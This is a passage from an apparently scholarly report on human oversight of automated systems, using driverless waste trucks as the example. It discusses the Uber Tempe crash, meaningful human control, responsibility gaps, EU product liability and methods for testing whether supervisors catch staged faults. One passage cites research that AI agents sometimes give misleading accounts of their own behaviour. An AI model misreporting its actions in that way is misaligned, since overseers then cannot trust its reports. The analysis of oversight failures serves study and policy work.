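In July 2023 the backup driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers gave a different account of the phones, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. On either account, she was looking at a phone while the car drove itself. Her lawyers also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the vehicle.

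### Whether the usual remedies work

Uber may have run its tests badly, and better management might fix these failures. After the crash, Uber tried most of the standard remedies. It restored the second operator, revised the training and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

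The NTSB judged that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the problem. But testing resumed at up to 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop, too little driving to show which change worked.

The case for alerts is strongest when the danger is rare. Bainbridge argues that people need artificial help to notice unlikely events quickly. But timing is critical. In Volvo's simulation, the factory-fitted warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, whereas Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before.

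False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the waste fleet makes 5,000 stops a day and someone is in real danger at one in 10,000. An alarm that detects 99% of these dangers, but also goes off at 1% of safe stops, would sound about 50 times a day and detect a real danger only about once every two days. About 99% of the alarms would be false, so a supervisor who ignored them all would be right that often.

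A less sensitive alarm would give fewer false warnings but miss more real dangers. Only better detection can reduce both kinds of error. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the one-second pause, though only at speeds up to 25 mph.

People also come to depend on alerts. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing all but one person on board. The crew hadn't set the wing flaps properly and relied on a warning system that failed to sound.

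Driver monitoring would almost certainly have detected Vasquez's inattention in Tempe. Seven of Vasquez's 23 glances away from the road in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a chime might have sounded several times before Herzberg came into view. In a control room, an eye-tracking camera could detect that nobody had looked at a moving truck for 20 seconds.

A camera can't detect whether someone understands what they are looking at. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment saw the facts but failed to understand the situation. In the same way, a supervisor can look at a yard and still believe the software's label for it when the label is wrong.

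Training is better at maintaining skills than at keeping people alert. Simulators let people practise rare events, and Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. People can't rehearse unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general strategies. Vasquez had passed Uber's course, which included jaywalking pedestrians and motorised dummies.

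Rotating staff can counter fading attention, but each new supervisor needs time to catch up. If attention fades after about 30 minutes and a newcomer needs 15 to understand the situation, half of each 30-minute watch is spent catching up. A few residential streets are much simpler than a chemical plant, so catching up probably takes less time there, but a company should measure it before choosing a rota. Uber's revised two-hour limit was much longer than half an hour.

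Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explanations and information about the system's uncertainty, but the evidence that explanations reduce automation bias is disappointing so far. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant improvement when the AI explained its answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may take fluent wording or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate, and that AI agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

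An explanation helps most when the supervisor can check it quickly. A picture of the yard with the blind corner shaded grey shows the supervisor where to look, whereas the message "Yard clear" makes it easy to agree without checking.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the assumption behind most of these remedies. It argues that training, procedures, design and automation treat variation in how people work as a fault, although few of them would work without people's ability to adapt. For example, a supervisor who slows the trucks because she knows there is a street party is departing from procedure, and the company should want her to. This is a good reason to give supervisors discretion, but it doesn't help a supervisor notice a failure after three hours of watching normal driving.

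The most reliable remedy is to stop depending on people's constant attention. Bainbridge recommends that a system shut itself down where this is simple and cheap, though an aircraft in flight cannot do so.

### What carries over to waste trucks

A driverless waste truck can usually stop safely, and a needless stop normally delays it by only a few minutes. The manufacturer can therefore set it to stop and request help whenever its software is uncertain, and the request brings back the supervisor's attention. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash, had to notice the danger without an alert, within a few seconds, at 45 mph.

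A truck sends no request for help, though, when it mistakes a child's scooter for cardboard. Such mistakes will be rare and will look like normal driving, and people monitor worst under those conditions, so a waste company shouldn't rely on its remote supervisor to catch them. Independent emergency braking, like the system Uber switched off, is a much better defence.

Boredom may also be less of a problem than in the experiments, because a supervisor with eight trucks sending requests at the rate assumed earlier is busy about 80% of the time. The greater danger is that the supervisor turns to each truck without knowing what it was doing. The screen could replay the previous ten seconds and show the planned path before it offers the approve button. As the trucks improve and requests become rarer, the company will be tempted to give each supervisor more trucks, which keeps the supervisor busy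 but leaves less time to understand each scene.

Loss of driving skill matters for a loader trained to move a stalled truck, who may not have driven one for two years when an ambulance needs to get past. An hour of driving every month would be a small precaution. The loss hardly matters for a supervisor who never drives.

The loader may also be the person whose trust in the automation is most dangerous. A loader who has seen the truck stop for people thousands of times may no longer check before stepping behind it. Handling bins does keep the loader active, though, and someone standing beside the truck often has a better view than any camera.

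## Meaningful human control and responsibility

If a supervisor approves a driverless truck's request to reverse and the truck backs into a man crouching beside a skip, his family will ask who is responsible. Everyone involved can blame someone else. The supervisor relied on software that had marked the yard as clear, the engineers who trained the software have never seen the yard, and the waste company bought a truck that an authority had approved.

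"Meaningful human control" is one answer to this problem. It requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to people who can fairly be held responsible. This goes further than putting a person in the loop, because it covers what that person knows and has the power to change, as well as whether the truck waits for their input.

### A phrase from the campaign against autonomous weapons

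The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group, which says it coined the words "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Article 36, 2016). The group is named after a rule in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and the name has nothing to do with the AI Act.

In March 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that the promise was too vague. The promise also seemed to contradict the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system could apply the laws of war. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so a government could describe almost any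 weapon as being under human control, which is why the word "meaningful" was added.

The group made three demands for every attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why the system suggested a particular object. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

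That November the group wrote a memo, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), for diplomats meeting in Geneva. It argued that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, and gave the example of someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. A fleet supervisor who clicks through yard requests is in much the same position.

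The memo also treated limits of space and time as a form of control. Its example is the sensor-fused weapon, which searches an area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first match it finds. The commander picks the area but not the target, and the search is short. If the area is small, the commander can find out what else is in it, such as a school bus with a warm engine. The larger the area and the longer the search, the less the commander can know. Likewise, the operator of a waste truck can know more about what it will encounter if it works on six mapped streets for two hours than if it may go anywhere in the city all day.

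UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without the words "individual attacks". People could then use it to mean control over a whole weapon system, or only over its critical functions. The same ambiguity arises with driverless waste trucks, because a city may control the fleet as a whole while nobody controls a particular truck as it reverses.

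### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to define meaningful human control. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. If someone with agoraphobia sees an injured person in the street but can't go out to help, the process behind their inaction doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.

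Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to people who act through machines. They set two conditions and regard both as necessary:

- Tracking: the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of how the system affects the world.

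The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief when the fact was true and would not hold it when the fact was false. A system can give correct answers without tracking the facts. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its wolf photographs had snow in them. A waste truck could learn to recognise its loaders by their high-visibility jackets. It would then brake correctly in trials where every loader wore a jacket, but not for a loader who had taken the jacket off on a hot day.

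Tracking requires a truck to respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it, as well as to the facts. A truck may correctly detect an ambulance waiting behind it and still stay where it is because nobody programmed it to make way. Anyone responsible for the truck would want it to move, so it does not track their reasons.

The reasons relevant to tracking may belong to a designer, a company or a legislature rather than the system's operator, and they don't have to be good reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander culpable. A waste company that knowingly ran trucks past a school at the busiest time to save money would also be in control, so people could blame it.

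The standard example of tracing is the drunk driver. At the moment of the crash he can't control the car properly, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. In an organisation, someone else may have made the earlier choice.

The tracing condition can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the truck's engineers know that its software is poor at detecting crouching people, but assume that supervisors will handle these cases. The supervisor accepts that she is responsible but doesn't know about this weakness. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the condition. A short session in the supervisors' training course might be enough to fix this, which would make it one of the cheaper safety measures.

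Tracking is harder to apply because it doesn't determine whose reasons count. A resident wants a clear pavement, the company wants the round finished by ten, and the loader wants time to look behind him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it. Their definition is therefore more useful for exposing such disagreements than for settling them.

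### Distant reasons and the 2016 Tesla crash

Reasons can be close to an action or far from it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) call an intention to brake now "proximal" and a plan to get home safely "distal". Social norms and laws are more distant still. Drivers usually hold the nearest reasons, while companies, regulators and society hold the more distant ones.

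They apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot only assists the driver, who was supposed to stay alert. In one sense he had control, because the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that. It failed to detect the lorry, and it hadn't slowed down and pulled over earlier, when he hadn't reacted to its repeated warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, because the driver had stopped pursuing his general aim of arriving safely and the car was not built to do this for him.

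A waste truck would have the same defect if it obeyed every command from its supervisor but kept driving after the supervisor collapsed at the desk. Germany addresses a similar case by requiring a truck to go to its safe state when the radio link fails. Everyone responsible for the truck would want it to stop then, even though nobody is telling it to.

On this view, more automation can come with more human control. A truck that reliably keeps to the city's speed limit follows the city's reasons more closely than a human driver who speeds because they are late. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* concludes that an engineer who developed the software or a policymaker who regulated its use might exercise control over a vehicle and so be partly responsible for it.

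This stretches the ordinary meaning of "control" a long way, since the policymaker may not know that the truck is out today. Tracing sets a limit, because someone must still understand what the truck can do and know that others may hold them responsible.

### Four properties for engineers

Critics have said that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to answer them in *Meaningful human control* with four properties that a design team can work on.

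One proposal is to widen the operating conditions into a "moral operational design domain", which states what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A truck may be able to collect bins outside a primary school at half past eight in the morning, but the city may decide that it shouldn't.

Another property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's limits. It would be dangerous if the supervisor thought a truck was waiting for her approval when it would in fact proceed unless she objected.

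The third property is that nobody in charge should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A stop button gives a supervisor authority, but if the picture arrives too late for her to press the button, she lacks the ability, and it would be wrong to hold her responsible for a collision.

Finally, explicit links should connect the system's actions with human decisions, in both directions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

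Engineers, philosophers and designers developed the four properties through discussion and illustrated them with two imagined cases, an automated car and a hiring system. Nobody had shown by experiment that systems with these properties cause less harm. The group's support for the 2018 theory isn't independent, because the group was also based at Delft and included van den Hoven. The rule about responsibility, authority and ability is still useful, because a waste company can apply it to a job description in an afternoon.

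### Three versions of the fleet

In one version of the example fleet, the supervisor is excellent and always attentive but can only stop a truck, while a dispatcher sets the routes. One morning the supervisor sees a truck heading for a street full of children on their way to school. She can stop it in the road or let it continue, but either way it will be back the next day. The truck's behaviour can reflect her immediate reasons for stopping it, but not her view that it shouldn't be there at that hour.

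Whether this fleet is under meaningful human control depends on the dispatcher. If he reads her reports and changes the route, her reasons affect what the trucks do. If nobody reads them, she understands the danger but can't remove it, because the dispatcher, who could, doesn't know about it. The company could not then fairly blame her for an accident caused by the route.

A second version has no live supervisor. The city has limited the trucks to 10 km/h, to twelve mapped streets and to the hours between nine and eleven, and a separate device enforces these limits. At 10 km/h, even with the median braking delay in Taylor's car tests, a truck needs about 4 metres to stop, so it would not hit the child who steps out 8 metres ahead.

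This fleet does well on the tracking condition, since the city's concern for pedestrians shapes every movement. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on the official who signed the limits. The condition holds if she knows what the trucks fail to detect and that residents may come to her after an accident. It may not hold if she copied the same limits from the manufacturer's brochure.

Many people would say that a fleet without a supervisor can't be under human control. The same dispute arose over weapons. Peter Asaro and others insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda thought that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures keep control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can have control without being close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt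 that commanders who follow the procedures always understand the weapon.

For the waste fleet, the main weakness of prior limits is that they reflect only the reasons somebody thought of. A burst water main or a street party on a Tuesday morning won't be among them. The city therefore needs somebody who can take the trucks off the road at short notice, even if nobody watches them. (German law would not allow this version anyway, because it requires a natural person to be available for each vehicle.)

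In a third version, the supervisor must approve every movement. Each of eight trucks needs approval to pull away about once a minute, so a request arrives every 7.5 seconds on average. If a proper look takes 15 seconds, she can check at most half of them. This fleet has the most human involvement on paper, but if she clicks to keep up, she will approve a movement whether or not a man is crouching behind the truck. Her approval then fails Nozick's test, even though the trucks still move according to her clicks.

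*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. The manager who set the workload is probably responsible for an accident in this fleet, provided they understood how that workload would affect the checks.

The fleet with no live supervisor comes closest of the three to meeting the two conditions, at least for foreseeable dangers. This suggests that the number of people in the control room is a poor measure of control.

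### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that no arrangement of this kind can fully work. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But he argues that neither can be responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody can, in principle, predict its behaviour. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

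The argument has three premises:

1. When a machine seriously harms someone, somebody ought to be answerable.
2. People are answerable only for what they control.
3. Nobody controls what an autonomous system does.

If nobody controls the truck's actions, and people are answerable only for what they control, then nobody is answerable when the truck hits the man in the yard. Somebody ought to be, but the argument is valid, so avoiding its conclusion means rejecting or weakening a premise.

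**Must somebody be answerable?** The company and the city chose to run the trucks, benefit from them, and impose the risk on people who had no say. This makes even a rare fatal failure of a well-made truck different from a storm that brings down a branch and kills a passer-by, when people grieve without looking for a culprit.

Having someone answerable may also help prevent harm. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* warns that the people involved may not be able, motivated or willing enough to prevent harm where there are gaps in responsibility. "Answerable" can mean several things, including deserving blame, owing the victim an explanation, and having a duty to stop the same thing happening again. The premise is most plausible if it requires the last two, because an accident can call for an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

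A drunk driver who crashes is a counterexample to the claim that people answer only for what they control, if control means control at the moment of the crash. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, where they separate being answerable from being blameworthy. Others can demand reasons from an answerable person. She may reply that what happened wasn't wrong, or that it was wrong but it would be unfair to blame her. Blame becomes appropriate only if neither answer works.

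Baum and colleagues argue that people can be answerable without being at fault, much as the law sometimes imposes liability without fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The company had no chance to respond to the particular man behind the skip, but months earlier it could have taken precautions against reversing into people.

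The reply is persuasive for kinds of harm that people can name in advance, such as reversing accidents, but it is less clear what it means for kinds that nobody had imagined. Baum and colleagues also restrict their account to a single person who supervises an AI system, leaving aside cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. Driverless waste collection involves a waste company, a city and a manufacturer, so the idea may carry over, but the full account does not.

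If it did carry over, the problem might be too many answerable parties rather than none. Baum and colleagues deny that more responsibility for one party means less for the others. On that view, the manufacturer and the waste company could each be fully answerable for the same injury. Each might still refer the victim's family to the other, but the family would be entitled to an answer from both.

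Nobody controls an autonomous truck if control means deciding each of its movements, but the city does if control means deciding where, when and how fast the truck may move. *The responsibility gap* relies mainly on unpredictability, which matters less under the second meaning. Nobody can predict exactly how the truck will steer round a parked van, but if the speed limiter works, anyone can predict that it won't do so at more than 10 km/h.

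Some gap remains, because a truck can injure someone in an unexpected way without breaking any limit. Limits tight enough to exclude every injury would also prevent the truck from collecting waste. But the gap is much narrower than the argument implies, and its size depends on how carefully people set the limits.

### Oversight exercised in advance

Baum and colleagues explain in some detail what it means to oversee a system before it acts. They write about AI agents, software that plans and carries out many steps by itself, and their example is one that handles a researcher's correspondence. The agent would save her no time if she approved every message, but if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, she might be too late to prevent harm.

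She instead writes down what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the purposes of the work, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it must weigh, and when it must ask a person. For the waste fleet, the purpose might be to empty every bin on the listed streets, with people's safety ahead of the timetable. The boundaries would include the speed limit and a ban on reversing across cycle paths. The considerations would include noise and keeping the pavement passable for wheelchairs. A truck would have to call a person after any contact with an object it couldn't identify.

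The city then runs the fleet, inspects the results and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal patterns that nobody would see on a live screen. The researcher's agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it has declined mostly students, whom she particularly wants to help. Similarly, a truck might skip bins only when parked cars block them, which is sensible each time, but after a month the records might show that most of the skipped bins are on one estate with narrow streets.

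A choice about a system counts as oversight only if someone can revise it during the system's life. Baum and Laux's taxonomy of human roles classes a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. A speed limit that the manufacturer had permanently fixed in the hardware might be an excellent safety measure, but it would not give the city any oversight of the vehicle.

Advance oversight can break down at several points, and Baum and colleagues use these to identify who is responsible. If the city forgot about the school, the fault lies in the city's agenda. The manufacturer is at fault if the truck broke a limit it had been given, or if the city excluded school hours but the software applied this only to lesson times and let the truck past as children were arriving. If the monthly records showed the problem and nobody read them, the city is at fault. These distinctions are useful because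 after an accident each party will prefer a different account of what went wrong.

The most serious objection is that this paperwork may create only an illusion of control. A city could keep an agenda, an inspection schedule and a file of revisions without changing anything the trucks do. Baum and colleagues accept this danger and claim only that their framework makes the illusion easier to detect. They add that if a system can't follow such an agenda, its use should be postponed.

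Waste trucks have an advantage because engineers can enforce and check a speed limit or a map boundary with simple devices. A rule such as "give way to anyone who looks unsure" is much harder to enforce, and a city should be suspicious of a manufacturer that promises compliance without evidence.

Baum and colleagues treat limits set beforehand as complementing the stop button rather than replacing it, with the agenda stating when a person must step in. They argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act.

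### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks a human overseer may protect the machine's reputation more than the public. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest human, protects the technological system by taking the blame for an event over which they had limited control.

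One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although a panel light had misled them about a stuck valve. In the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The remote supervisor of a waste fleet would be an obvious candidate for similar blame, especially in the design where the supervisor approves every movement, because each approval would be recorded with a name and time.

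The concept does not excuse every operator, and some are at fault, as the safety driver in Tempe was. An operator's responsibility depends on how much control they had and whether others contributed. The NTSB's report on Tempe is a good model because it covered both her inattention and the failures of Uber and Arizona.

The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, is a direct remedy if the company applies it before an accident. If the job description makes the supervisor responsible for every reversing movement, the company should have to show that she has time to check each one.

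### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

Ben Green objects to the policies themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Wilson and colleagues, who build on his work, quote his warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

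An agency could buy a poor algorithm and claim that adding a human reviewer fixes it. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review its case.

Green's evidence comes mainly from people judging an algorithm's advice, such as a risk score for a defendant. Some supervision of trucks is easier. When a truck has stopped at a blocked road, the supervisor deciding which way it should go has time to answer a concrete question and can often see whether the answer was right. The failures with risk scores therefore don't show that this supervisor is useless.

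His point about adoption applies almost unchanged, however, because a city that buys driverless trucks is a government agency buying an algorithm. If the manufacturer's safety case relies on a remote supervisor to catch the driving system's errors, the city should ask for evidence of how many errors supervisors caught in trials and how many trucks each was watching.

Abolishing the oversight requirement would not solve the problem either, because a loader or resident who reported a dangerous truck might then find nobody with the authority to stop it. Green's proposal, which keeps the requirement and adds a duty to prove that oversight works, is probably the better reform.

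Wilson and colleagues' charge of humanwashing is about language. They suggest asking whether a person described as "in the loop" helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect they have and what evidence there is for it. A person with no evident effect is probably there for appearances. A buyer could check a brochure for driverless trucks against these questions in about five minutes.

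The test could be unfair to a supervisor whose value lies in preventing rare accidents. If she prevents one serious accident in three years, a six-month trial may show no effect. A company should then at least be able to show that she notices and stops staged failures, since otherwise it has no reason to believe she would stop a real one.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive changes

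People injured by a machine need compensation, which philosophical accounts of responsibility don't provide. In the EU, much of the law on who must pay it will come from the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive, it makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. The revision adapts this rule to software.

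| Matter | Directive of 1985 | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Disputed whether software is a product | Software is a product, including AI |
| Defects that arise after the sale | The manufacturer is usually not liable | The manufacturer is liable if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates under its control |
| Proof | The injured person proves the damage, the defect and the causal link | Same starting point, but courts can order disclosure of evidence and must presume a defect or causal link in some cases |
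| Damage | Death, injury, and private property above a threshold of €500 | Also covers medically recognised psychological harm and loss of private data, with no threshold |

These changes narrow the responsibility gap for compensation. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must take into account the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A truck maker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known that crouching people are difficult to detect.

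The rules on proof matter because an injured cyclist can't inspect a truck's software. Once the cyclist has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its own evidence, which might include test results and the log of requests to the remote supervisor. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the truck was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the truck broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. For a truck, such a rule would come from type-approval law.

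The directive also partly remedies moral crumple zones. If a defective truck injures someone and the supervisor was also slow to react, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the waste company under national law. This rule is not new, but it matters more when manufacturers sell vehicles that rely on human supervisors. A claimant could also argue that a truck is defective if its safety depends on constant human attention, because lapses of attention are foreseeable. No court appears to have decided this.

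A loader is in a weaker position than a passer-by. He can claim compensation if he is injured, but the court may reduce it if he was partly at fault. The manufacturer may argue that he was, because he had a stop button and didn't press it.

The directive changes less for the waste company, which is not liable under these rules merely because it operates the truck. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the truck outside the original maker's control, for example by retraining the detection software on its own camera footage, and then puts it back into service. If the truck comes from outside the EU, the importer is liable alongside the manufacturer, so the company should check whether it is the importer.

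National law still governs claims against the company for its own mistakes, such as giving one supervisor too many trucks. In Germany the keeper of a motor vehicle is generally liable without fault, and an injured person would probably turn first to the vehicle's insurer, as after any traffic accident. Elsewhere they may have to prove negligence. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made some of those claims easier. EU law therefore now gives injured people more help in claims against manufacturers for faulty software than in claims against operators for poor staffing.

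The new rules cover only products that are placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A truck that a city bought and put into service in November 2026 stays under the old rules, so two identical trucks on the same street may fall under different rules for years.

The directive does not cover some kinds of harm. For example, a loader who loses overtime because the rota program scored him unfairly has suffered no injury or property damage, so he would have to rely on employment, discrimination or data protection law.

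## How to test whether oversight works

It takes a trial to find out whether the person in the control room would stop a driverless truck in time. Checking that the truck has a stop button and that somebody is on duty is quick, but it doesn't show how that person would react. The AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no pass mark, and Article 14 doesn't apply directly to trucks. A city that wants proof therefore has to decide what would count as proof and put it in the purchase contract.

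### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment to see whether overseers catch errors.

Langer and colleagues take their sample checklist items almost straight from Article 14. The auditor would confirm that there is a stop button, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI. A waste company could meet these requirements with a stop button, a training slide and a signed attendance sheet. They accept that checklists are efficient, but warn that a company can pass one without reducing any risk. An auditor could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. Without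 concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, since a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, is more useful because several items call for measurements, including the error detection rate, the operators' average reaction time and how often they override the system. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a very low rate may mean that the truck drives very well or that the supervisors aren't paying attention. The EDPS says that the checklist is not a formal compliance test.

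In an experiment, people oversee an AI system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether they correct them properly. This measures what matters legally, but it needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom a small waste company won't have. Results from one setting may not hold in another. No one has settled how often to repeat the experiment, for example after each software update or change of staff, and the later version of *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* still treats this as an open problem.

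Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. For a truck, it makes more sense to start with experiments on anything that could injure someone within seconds, and leave training records and shift lengths to the checklist. One of their main worries is that nobody can say what the right answer was, because fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once. This is much less of a problem for a truck, because there is a definite answer to whether it would have hit the man behind the skip.

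A draft European standard on human oversight may eventually help. The edition from the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. It has clauses on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

### What effective oversight has to achieve

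Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A supervisor looking attentive or intervening often therefore does not by itself show that oversight works.

Human oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice bad behaviour. Synergy means that people and machine together do better than either would alone, which requires people not to intervene when the machine is right. A manufacturer that tests only how quickly supervisors answer a truck's requests has tested little beyond handover.

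The framework also helps to work out why a supervisor failed to prevent an accident. It covers missing information, such as a camera that didn't show the man, which a better camera would fix. It also covers problems that a better camera wouldn't fix, such as lapses of attention or understanding, a lack of authority or skill to act, and a stop command that came too late to work.

### Five measures

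Testers need to plant faults, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard. The paper uses these faults to test a software monitor in simulated driving, but the format suits tests of people too. For the example fleet, one fault might be that the ADS classifies a crouching adult as part of a skip (type). It would start when the truck begins reversing into a yard (trigger) and last until the truck stops (duration). The ADS would not detect him at all (severity), so the truck may crush him (hazard). Writing this down before the test stops the manufacturer from deciding afterwards that an awkward fault was unrealistic.

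| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's detection rate | Faults the supervisor catches in time ÷ faults the automation misses |
| Combined rate | (Faults the automation handles + faults the supervisor catches) ÷ all staged faults |
| Time to a safe state | Moment the truck is safe − moment the fault begins |
| Wrong-intervention rate | Needless interventions ÷ situations that needed none |
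| Harm avoided | Harm without the supervisor − harm with the supervisor |

If a manufacturer averages the time to a safe state over only the faults that supervisors caught, it leaves out the worst cases, in which the truck never reached a safe state. It should count those times as infinite and report the median over all the faults the automation missed. The measured time should also include any period when a stopped truck blocks the street. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which emergency crews had to contact remote staff or switch off the self-driving function themselves.

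Wrong answers to a vehicle's questions are also wrong interventions, and they need their own count. In the school bus case that Senator Markey's office cited, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for the bus in January 2026 and asked its remote staff whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, without a crash. The car might have passed the bus even without her answer, so the case doesn't clearly show a person making a vehicle less safe. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already issued a recall in December, because Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that school year when its cars illegally passed school buses.

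Measuring the harm avoided therefore requires comparing the supervised system with the same system unsupervised. Nobody should run it unsupervised on a public street, but a simulator can replay each scenario with the supervisor's commands removed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) did something similar with a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. The researchers planted failures, recorded when remote operators stepped in, and simulated what happened next. They allowed one intervention per mission to keep participants comparable. A trial of waste trucks would have to drop that limit to count repeated needless stops.

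A high detection rate may only mean that a supervisor presses the button readily. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell danger from normality, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrong-intervention rate)

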